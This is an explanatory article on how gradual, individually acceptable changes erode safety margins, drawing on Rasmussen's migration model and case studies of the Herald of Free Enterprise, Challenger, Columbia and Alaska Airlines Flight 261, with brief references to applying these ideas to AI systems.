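# Drift into unsafe states: how flexibility erodes safety in organisations, machines and AI systems

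## What drift is and how flexibility produces it

In safety research, drift is the gradual movement of a system's normal operation towards conditions in which an accident can happen. It consists of small changes that seem acceptable to the people who make them. For example, a crew skips a check that never finds anything, a committee lengthens an inspection interval, or engineers put existing software to a new use. Because work continues without incident as these changes add up, few people notice that the room for error has shrunk.

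Researchers developed the idea of drift from industrial and transport accidents. Its best-known form comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who had spent decades on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described a "migration" of behaviour towards accident. Sidney Dekker, an aviation safety researcher, named the pattern "drift into failure". In *Why we need new accident models* (2004), he defined it as a slow, incremental movement of operations towards the edge of their safety envelope, and stressed that it involves ordinary people doing ordinary work in organisations that must stay both safe and in business.

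### Systems, hazards and margins

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together do a job, treated as a single system. A ferry system, for example, includes the hull, the crew, the company that sets the timetable, the ports and the maritime regulator. Rasmussen draws such a system as a stack of levels, with government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the hazardous physical process at the bottom. Laws, policies and plans pass down the stack, while logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up it. Technology changes faster than management structures, which change faster than legislation.

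The same definition fits AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses the term "AI system" to cover the model, its data and its user interface, along with the review and approval processes, the purchasing practices and the incentives of the people involved.

Most of the other terms come from system safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of American aerospace work in the 1950s. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The loss may be a death or an injury, but also damaged property, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, writes the relation as a formula:

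Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident

By this definition, two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are a hazard, whether or not they collide. A collision also depends on things like visibility and how attentive the pilots are. Merely having two aircraft in the same sky is not a hazard, because air traffic control can't do its job without aircraft in the sky. The definition therefore excludes states that a system must be in to do its job, and keeps the ones that designers can do something about. It also doesn't refer to failure. Kroll and colleagues stress, following Leveson, that accidents can happen when every component works exactly as specified.

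A safety constraint is a condition, such as minimum separation, that must always hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. The safety boundary is the limit beyond which people can no longer reliably control the operation, and the margin is the operation's current distance from that boundary.

Safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any single part. Leveson points out that an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in. The danger also depends on what happens outside the system. When a chemical plant is built far from any town, people tend to move closer over time because they work there or because the land is cheap. A gas release that would have harmed nobody in the plant's first year can then kill many people in its thirtieth.

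### Three kinds of flexibility

Flexibility is the freedom to change how a system works without rebuilding it. Drift needs it, and so does nearly all useful work.

Some of this flexibility lies in the discretion that any job leaves to the person doing it. A worker can meet every objective and still have many choices about how and when to do the work. A written procedure is usually designed around one task, but the worker has several in hand at once, under local conditions that the procedure's writer could not foresee. Rasmussen concluded that rules and instructions are in practice "never followed to the letter". He pointed to studies of nuclear power operators, who repeatedly modify their instructions even though their work is among the most tightly controlled there is. He also pointed to civil servants, who can go on strike simply by working to rule, since an organisation without this discretion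 would more or less stop.

Rules can also change. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed prescriptions, far too long for industries whose technology was changing quickly. Lawmakers increasingly turned to general duties, such as requiring an employer to provide a workplace free of recognised hazards, and left the company to work out how. People who know the work then write the detailed rules, but safety becomes one criterion among several in everyday business decisions, and a company can rewrite its own rule when the rule becomes expensive. A revised rule is harder to spot as a danger than a shortcut is, because the company has approved it. An auditor who checks the work against the current rules will find nothing wrong, even if the same work would have been a violation last year.

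Metal machines are hard to change because materials have limits and every new part costs money and takes up space. Software has few of these constraints, so the limit becomes people's ability to understand what they have built. Leveson calls this danger the curse of flexibility, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) describes generative AI as its epitome. A software update can change every copy of a program on the same day, whereas a worker's shortcut affects one shift or perhaps one site.

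### Rasmussen's model of migration

Rasmussen proposed explaining accidents by the forces that shape behaviour over months and years, rather than by human error. He noted that accident reviews often put 70 to 80 per cent of cases down to human error. But if nobody follows the rules to the letter, an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke one, often by following established practice. This explains little, because people had been breaking the same rule on days when nothing went wrong.

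His model starts from all the ways in which a crew or a company could do its work, which he pictures as points in a space. Three boundaries enclose the usable part of that space:

- the boundary to economic failure, beyond which the organisation cannot pay its way;
- the boundary to unacceptable workload, beyond which people cannot or will not do what the work demands;
- the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, which is the safety boundary.

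The organisation's current way of working is a point between them. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) call it the operating point in *Going solid*, a later paper that applies the model to hospitals.

The operating point is always moving, because someone is off sick, a delivery comes late, or a worker tries another way of doing the job out of curiosity. Rasmussen compares this constant small variation to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two gradients give the otherwise random movement a direction. Management creates a gradient towards lower cost through budgets and targets, and workers find their own gradient towards less effort. People repeat the variations that save money or effort and drop those that take more of either. After enough repetitions, the operating point has moved away from economic failure and overload and towards the safety boundary. If it crosses that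 boundary and the crossing cannot be undone, an accident may follow.

In this account, drift doesn't require anyone to be reckless. Leveson adds that drift is systematic because it is a search for better performance. It should therefore be predictable, and an organisation should be able to prevent it by design or detect it with leading indicators, which are measurements that show risk rising before an accident.

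Dekker argues that the third boundary pushes back less hard than the other two because feedback is imbalanced. Savings are easy to measure, and an early arrival brings an immediate, tangible benefit, but the amount of safety the crew gave up to achieve it is very hard to quantify. If the aircraft landed safely, the decision looks safe, and the success becomes the baseline for the next small step. Cook and Rasmussen go further, arguing that the position of the safety boundary is uncertain in practice and that only accidents give unambiguous information about it.

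Organisations deal with the uncertainty by setting their own limit, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary, short of where they think the real boundary lies. If operation crosses this limit without reaching the real boundary, the result is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and people hurry to bring the work back inside. But the gradients reward operating close to the limit, and sometimes a little beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". When no accident follows, the organisation gets used to the new position and the limit creeps outwards. A painful, well-publicised accident usually moves it back in a single step, but in the quiet period that follows it can start to creep outwards again. In Rasmussen's model, safety campaigns act as a counter-gradient, but they work only while somebody keeps up the pressure.

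Better equipment does not necessarily widen the safety margin. Rasmussen expected people to adapt to it and use up the gain, and cited radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. Their safety then depends on how well they can recover after going too far. If the new equipment also makes loss of control more sudden, the system can end up less safe than before.

The size of the movements matters as well as the position. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where surgeons were finishing a routine operation and the recovery room had no space for the patient. One patient in the recovery room needed an intensive care bed, but that bed held someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed, in turn, held a man who was ready to go home, so the operating theatre was held up until a relative came to collect him. Hospitals normally have enough slack to absorb such a delay, but the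 drive for efficiency removes slack, and this hospital stayed full for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen use a term from nuclear engineering and say the hospital had "gone solid", like a boiler with no steam left in it. Once every unit depends on every other, the movements become larger, and a margin that was wide enough for small movements may no longer be sufficient.

This model is qualitative. Nobody has put units on its axes, and Cook and Rasmussen conceded in 2005 that researchers had done little or nothing to establish where a real organisation's operating point lies or how it moves. Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from court reports on disasters, including the chemical plant accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the ferry accident at Zeebrugge. He found a systematic migration under cost pressure where others had seen a coincidence of independent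 failures. The cases are persuasive, but he knew how each had ended, so they don't show whether anyone can recognise drift without hindsight.

### How defence in depth hides the movement

Designers of hazardous systems almost always provide several protections, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. This strategy, known as defence in depth, works, but it also means that nothing visible happens when someone breaks or neglects one protection. This side effect is central to Rasmussen's account.

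Suppose a plant has three protections, each of which independently fails one time in a hundred when needed. All three fail together one time in a million. If a manager lets one protection lapse to save money, the chance of total failure rises to one in ten thousand, and if a second lapses, it rises to one in a hundred. If the plant needs its protections ten times a year, the average time between accidents falls from 100,000 years to 1,000, and then to 10. The risk has risen ten-thousandfold, but about nine years in ten still pass without an accident, so a manager who judges by results has no reason to think that anything has changed.

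How far one person can safely go also depends on protections that other people maintain. A shortcut that is harmless while those protections are intact may trigger an accident when they are not, and the person taking it usually cannot tell whether they are. These protections are unlikely to fail independently, because the same pressure to save money affects every department at once. Rasmussen therefore expected the protections to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever that pressure dominates.

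The 1984 Bhopal accident is a clear example of drift. When toxic gas escaped from the pesticide plant, the refrigeration system, the flare tower, the vent scrubber, the alarms and the water curtain were all out of action. These five systems were out of action because of common causes that had existed for a long time, although Leveson writes that it does seem a coincidence when only that night is considered. Rasmussen concluded from cases like this one that if somebody had removed the particular "root cause", another event would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. Nobody can test that claim on a single accident, but it does follow from the many ways in which a plant can lose its last working protection.

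### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Rasmussen's worked example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British roll-on/roll-off ferry, which vehicles board through large doors in the hull. On 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. As it neared the open sea, waves swept into the vehicle decks, and the ship quickly lost stability and capsized. It settled on a sandbar, which prevented a far larger loss of life. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The official inquiry's report had confirmed 188 of those deaths in September 1987.

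The safety constraint could hardly have been simpler: the doors must be shut before the ship leaves port. The inquiry, under Justice Barry Sheen, heard that the crewman responsible for closing them, an assistant bosun, was asleep in his cabin, and that the captain and the first officer sailed without confirming that he had done it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* (1987). An explanation in terms of human error could end there. Rasmussen traced the accident back through the design of the ship and the harbours, the management of cargo and passengers, the scheduling of traffic and the running of the vessel. On his argument, the people in each of these places lacked a piece of information that depended on somebody else:

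| Who decided | What they did | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Ship designers and shipyard | Analysed the ship's stability; added the weight of extra equipment | How heavily others would load the ship |
| Haulage companies | Sent lorries with excess loads as a matter of routine | How much stability the ship had to spare |
| Passenger managers | Let excess numbers aboard | What the vehicles on the same sailing weighed |
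| Berth designers at Calais and Zeebrugge | Fixed how a ship would have to dock at each port | Which ships would use the berth later, and with what crew routine |
| Operations managers | Moved the *Herald* to Zeebrugge; issued standing orders; put the crew under time pressure | What the crew left out in order to keep to time |
| Captain | Planned the departure | Whether the doors were shut |
| Crew | Settled into working patterns and rules of thumb | Whether anyone else would check the doors |

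The decisions in the first three rows made the ship less stable. The others changed how the crew docked and departed, and the constraint on the doors failed during these operations. Sheen found that the *Herald* had sailed well above its maximum permitted weight and that the company had issued differing and often confusing loading instructions at its various ports, but that the excess weight did not trigger the disaster. In the model, the overloading used up margin without itself taking the ship across the boundary, so a cargo manager who looked only at the results of overloading would have had no warning.

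The company's management knew of five earlier occasions on which ferries had sailed with the main bow doors open, all of them near misses, and had not reacted. Crews had also asked for a device on the bridge to confirm that the doors were closed. Management rejected one request for indicator lights with a note: "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" Whoever wrote that saw one protection, the crewman, and regarded a second as a waste of money. Defence in depth decays through this kind of reasoning, which is correct on an ordinary day.

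These facts fit Rasmussen's account less well than his diagram suggests. He stressed that decision-makers in separate departments could not see the whole situation. That is surely true of a haulage company, or of an engineer who designs a berth. But the ferry company's managers could see part of the drift, because they had five reports of the hazard and a request for an instrument that would have revealed it. Sheen described a "disease of sloppiness" that ran through the management from top to bottom, and said that the directors did not properly understand their duties. He also suspended the captain for one year and the first officer for two. Cost pressure may explain why a manager found the request easy to dismiss, but it does not show that he was unable to see the danger.

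Leveson uses the same ship to illustrate her view that safety is a control problem. A controller, whether a person, a department or a computer, needs four things to keep a process within limits: a goal, a means of acting on the process, feedback about its actual state, and an accurate model of how it works and what state it is in. If any one is missing, the controller may break a safety constraint while trying to keep it. The captain of the *Herald* presumably wanted to sail with the doors shut, and he could have stayed at the berth until they were. But the bridge had no indicator to give him feedback, and he wrongly believed that the doors were closed, so he left the mooring. The company's managers, by contrast, had received feedback but had not acted on it.

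Shortly after Sheen reported his findings, the British transport secretary, Paul Channon, announced criminal penalties for sailing with bow doors open. Such penalties give crews a stronger reason to shut the doors despite pressure to leave on time, but they do little to help a captain who is wrongly sure that the doors are shut. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them. On a car ferry, that could be as cheap as installing the lights the crew had asked for.

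## The Space Shuttle: how known damage became acceptable

NASA, the American space agency, investigated its warnings, unlike the *Herald*'s owners, who did nothing about five reports of ferries sailing with open doors. NASA's engineers measured the damage after shuttle flights, analysed it and presented it at formal reviews, but the safety margin still shrank.

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers had first found heat damage to this type of seal in November 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight.

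### The joint and its design standard

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster motor from steel cases stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch (7 mm) thick, closed the gap at each "field joint" between cases. On ignition, gas pressure was meant to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If that ring failed, the secondary ring was meant to seal the gap instead. Putty protected both rings from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage. NASA also required most shuttle subsystems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely after a failure.

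Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. Closely fitting insulation shielded the Titan's ring from the main force of the combustion pressure, but the shuttle's rings had only the putty in front of them. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design. The agency chose the company in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest, and judged the technical weaknesses easy to correct.

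In 1977 Thiokol tested a motor case by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The metal parts of the joint, which engineers had expected to press together, bent apart by up to 52 thousandths of an inch (1.3 mm), loosening the rings just when they had to seal the joint. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, asked for a redesign. In two memos, from 1978 and 1979, they warned of leaks and called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Thiokol doubted the measurements, and NASA kept the joint but used larger rings and thicker shims to tighten the fit.

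In November 1980, before the shuttle's first flight, NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", its category for parts whose total failure could destroy the shuttle but which have a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the backup, the secondary ring, would seal once the motor had passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

### How the limit moved

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the history of the seals flight by flight. These were the main steps:

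| Flight | What engineers found | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 53 thousandths of an inch deep | Did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint | Accepted some erosion on future flights |
| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary rings, and heat on a secondary ring for the first time, after the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
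| STS 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring that had never sealed, and erosion of the secondary ring behind it | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |
| STS 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and soot beyond primary rings in two field joints | Did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |

In December 1982, between the first two flights in the table, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring could not be relied on after the joint opened. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, a single point of failure. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Yet managers kept treating the secondary ring as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had assumed there would be two working seals except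 when the parts fitted unusually badly.

After the erosion on STS 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. A laboratory ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still sealed, and NASA approved the next flight on the basis of this margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 125 thousandths. The figures came from real engineering work, but engineers had stopped asking why gas was reaching the rings and were now asking how much of a ring the gas could burn away.

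On STS 51-B, the primary nozzle ring lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the calculated limit. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, concluded that it had never been able to seal and that putty had hidden the fault during the pre-launch leak check, when technicians blew air into the joint. The remedy was to check every nozzle at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why the failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the matching prediction for the field joints. He replied that the field joints were already checked at the higher pressure.

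But the stronger check also did damage. The air blew holes through the putty, and hot gas later shot through those holes at the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Mulloy and a Thiokol manager testified that they had known of the connection. They accepted more erosion to be surer that the ring was seated properly. That choice is defensible if the secondary ring works, but NASA had officially stopped assuming in 1982 that it would.

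Warnings also lost detail as they moved up through management. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature as a cause. At the top-level review, Marshall presented a single page that left out the temperature. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, requested closure while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger*'s launch, staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later said this was an error, but the closure kept the constraint from coming up at *Challenger*'s review.

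### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing overnight. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F (38°C) kept contact with the moving metal, a ring at 75°F (24°C) lost it for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F (10°C) had not regained it after ten minutes.

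That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission heard that George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Under the new rule, he said, the shuttle might have to wait until April. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind the rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the parts, replied that the soot from the cold flight was far worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

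Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that the motor was ready to fly, but that night they had tried and failed to prove that it would not work. *Challenger* took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C).

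The available data could have supported the engineers' case better than they realised. They had compared temperatures only among flights with damage and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. Of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, three had heat damage in the field joints, while all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The stronger leak check complicates this, because all four cold flights came after NASA had introduced it on the field joints. Among the 15 flights from then on, the chance is about 1 in 90. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, but the evidence was still much stronger than Thiokol's managers suggested when they returned to the call and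 described it as "inconclusive".

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The Commission's account suggested that managers under schedule pressure had overridden their engineers and broken safety rules. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, believed this too when she began her research, and was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. After studying NASA's archived documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations for close study and found, in the thirteenth month of the project, that the actions had complied with NASA's rules.

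She called what she found the normalization of deviance. It is the process by which a departure from the standard comes to count as normal, and at NASA it followed a sequence of five steps:

1. Engineers find a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They officially acknowledge it as a possible threat.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

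When the shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent. Engineers compared the next piece of damage with what they had accepted last time, rather than with the original standard of no damage, and the sequence began again. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, considers the first acceptance the critical one. After that, each step looked small and correct, and the people taking them did not notice that they all led in the same direction.

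Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody stopped the sequence. The first was the pattern of the evidence. Damaged flights alternated with clean ones, so each repair seemed to have worked. The cold of January 1985 looked like a freak event. Once erosion appeared on nearly every flight, engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the joint. The second was what she calls the culture of production, in which managers and engineers treated compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. Here Rasmussen's gradient towards lower cost influenced what a manager worked on. The third was "structural secrecy". Reviewers higher up depended on the project's own analysis, which became shorter and more certain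 at each level.

Vaughan's claim that staff followed the rules rests largely on what a waiver meant at NASA. The Commission's members took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, she says, a launch constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded an exception after that review. The words "acceptable risk", which shocked the Commission, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle, because in 1981 NASA had set up a formal procedure for judging the risks that remained after engineers had done what they could. She also points out that the engineers who opposed the launch had recommended earlier flights with the same joint. And if the managers had believed the morning launch was unsafe, they could have waited for the afternoon, when 40 to 50°F was forecast.

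Her account corrects the picture of managers who knowingly gambled with lives, but she goes too far when she writes that they abided by every launch decision rule. The Commission found that NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and that officials at that level did not know of this one. Marshall's own definition allowed a constraint to be lifted only if the problem was solved or there was good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could argue that the stronger leak check met this test for a ring that never sealed, but not for erosion, which everyone expected to recur. Some people at the agency also did not understand the danger. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said afterwards that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known that the seal had no reliable backup.

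Both accounts are compatible with drift, and the difference matters mainly for prevention. Enforcing the rules helps if people broke them, but would have changed little if the rules themselves allowed each new piece of damage to be accepted. Most of the record fits the second account. NASA's flexibility lay in its procedures for granting exceptions, which didn't limit how many exceptions could follow one another or how far the total could move from the original standard. People have since applied the idea well beyond spaceflight, and Kroll and colleagues are among those who apply it to AI.

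### Columbia and the foam

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing. Foam had been coming off the tank for years. A few days after the accident the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the same size and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

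The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents and found few differences. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, the board found that engineers had again seen an anomaly, analysed it and accepted it, and that each safe return had strengthened the belief that it was a maintenance matter and not a threat to the flight. Top-level reviews had again approved this judgement without testing it. NASA halted flights to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but did not halt them to fully analyse an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

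Vaughan testified to the Board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she describes in *NASA Revisited*. The Board therefore analysed the foam partly in terms of her concepts, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation of her theory. Still, the repetition is evidence against explaining *Challenger* by the failings of particular managers, because after 1986 NASA had transferred those managers or they had retired early. NASA had also repaired many known faults, set up systems to track anomalies and created a safety office at headquarters. But that office never received the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had called for, and the safety staff at each space centre were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

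The number of exceptions had also grown very large. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, compared with just over 4,000 components in the two most critical categories. A waiver allowed the shuttle to fly with a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. Many of these problems were presumably minor, and a machine as experimental as the shuttle could not have flown without some exceptions. But with thousands of waivers in force, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from one more. Foam remained a problem even though engineers had known about it for two decades and had tried repeatedly to stop it. Before the accident, NASA had also given shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to the next major launch for the International Space Station.

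### What 24 safe flights can prove

The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited are weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. If *p* is 1 in 25, this is 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent, so a shuttle that dangerous would quite often have completed all 24 flights safely.

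The same formula gives the highest loss rate consistent with 24 safe flights. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 0.12, so at 95 per cent confidence the loss rate could have been as high as about 12 per cent, or roughly one flight in eight. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100 in this way, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row. The shuttle made 135 flights in total and lost two. Before *Columbia*, it had flown safely 87 times since *Challenger*, a record consistent with a loss rate of up to about 3.4 per cent.

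A run of 24 successful flights is still some evidence of a low loss rate. It is about twice as likely if the rate is 1 in 100 as it is if the rate is 1 in 25, so a manager who began by thinking the two equally plausible should have ended up favouring the lower rate by about two to one. This modest shift assumes that the flights were alike. When operation is drifting, early flights with wide margins make later ones look safer than they are. The 24 flights also included no launch below 53°F, so they provided very little evidence about the risk of launching at 31°F.

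Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one round decides that the next is less risky. Vaughan rejects the comparison because NASA relied on engineering analysis as well as on its record. She is right about how the decisions were made, but the analysis had failed its clearest test on STS 51-B, when the erosion far exceeded the predicted maximum. The damage reports were much more informative than the count of safe landings. They showed that the nozzle joint on that flight had lost its primary seal and that only the secondary ring, which was also eroding, had kept the gas in.

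### How people respond to near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study management at Georgetown University, tested whether people learn from such events. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, along with NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

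In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Materials published by Dillon and Tinsley show that in one of these, both groups received data on the chance of failure, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so the result is hard to explain as sensible learning from new data. Some adjustment after a safe outcome is reasonable, but by the arithmetic above, one safe flight shifts the odds between a loss rate of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 25 by only about 3 per cent.

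The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes and offshore oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The two papers share two authors, and their participants responded to short written scenarios, whereas NASA's engineers worked in groups for years with detailed measurements. The experiments therefore make one part of Vaughan's account more plausible, but they don't show how much it contributed to either accident.

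The damage on STS 51-B could support either interpretation. Mulloy blamed a faulty ring that a better leak check would catch, while Boisjoly thought the flight had nearly ended in disaster. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Lund that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would mean loss of life. Within three weeks Thiokol had announced a task force to redesign the seals. While it worked, NASA launched five more shuttle missions and then *Challenger*'s final flight.

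## Alaska Airlines Flight 261: maintenance intervals lengthened step by step

Alaska Airlines changed its maintenance standard itself, whereas NASA kept its standard for the booster joint and signed exceptions to it. Between 1987 and 1996 the airline increased the interval between greasings of one part in the tail of its MD-80 airliners fivefold. Between 1985 and 1996 it nearly doubled the interval between measurements of that part's wear. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved or accepted the extensions. On 31 January 2000 the part failed on Flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the official report by the National Transportation Safety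 Board (NTSB), traces the changes through the airline's maintenance records.

### The jackscrew and its two protections

The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the back of an aircraft, and its angle helps hold the nose up or down. On the MD-80 it sits on top of the fin. Hinges hold its rear edge, and a single jackscrew holds its front edge. An electric motor adjusts the angle by turning this long steel screw inside a nut attached to the fin.

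The nut is bronze, which is softer than the screw, so nearly all the wear occurs on the nut. As its threads get thinner, the gap between them and the screw's threads, called end play, widens. A new assembly has 3 to 10 thousandths of an inch of end play, and the manufacturer's limit for replacement is 40 thousandths (1 mm). If the nut's threads wear away completely, no other part can do its job.

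Two kinds of maintenance protect against this. Greasing slows the wear, and the end-play check measures it. In the check, mechanics pull on the tailplane with a special tool and read the movement of the screw on a dial. Douglas, which designed the aircraft and later became part of Boeing, originally expected the nut to last 30,000 flight hours without inspection. It added the check in 1967, after six nuts had worn at 5.6 to 7.3 times the predicted rate.

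### How the intervals grew

Airlines group maintenance tasks into packages, known in rising order of size as A, B and C checks. Alaska Airlines tied both jackscrew tasks to these packages:

| Date | Greasing interval | End-play check interval | Grounds and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours | FAA approved the airline's first MD-80 programme |
| March 1987 | 500 hours | No change | Greasing moved to every B check |
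| July 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) | B checks abolished and C checks moved further apart; the C-check change needed FAA approval, but no record of the airline's case survives |
| February 1991 | 1,200 hours | No change | A checks moved further apart; justification unknown |
| December 1994 | 1,600 hours | No change | A checks moved further apart again; justification unknown |
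| April 1996 | No change | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) | Study of five aircraft; FAA approved the change after about a month |
| July 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | No change | Manufacturer's new figure of 3,600 hours; FAA inspector accepted it |
| April 2000 | 650 hours | 2,000 hours | FAA order after the crash |

In several of these steps, the airline lengthened the interval without changing the instruction for the task itself. From 1988 to 1996 greasing was scheduled at every eighth A check, and the interval grew because the airline moved the A checks further apart. The end-play check stayed at every second C check from 1985 until the crash, but the hours between end-play checks had almost doubled by 1999.

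Setting the interval in months instead of flight hours hid a further increase. Wear depends on hours flown, and the airline was flying its aircraft more hours each month. In 1988, 26 months meant about 6,400 hours. At the 1996 rate of use, it meant about 8,300, so more than half of the growth to 9,550 hours had happened before the airline asked for an extension. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or about 7,000 hours, whichever came first. Alaska was the only American airline to set a limit in months without one in hours.

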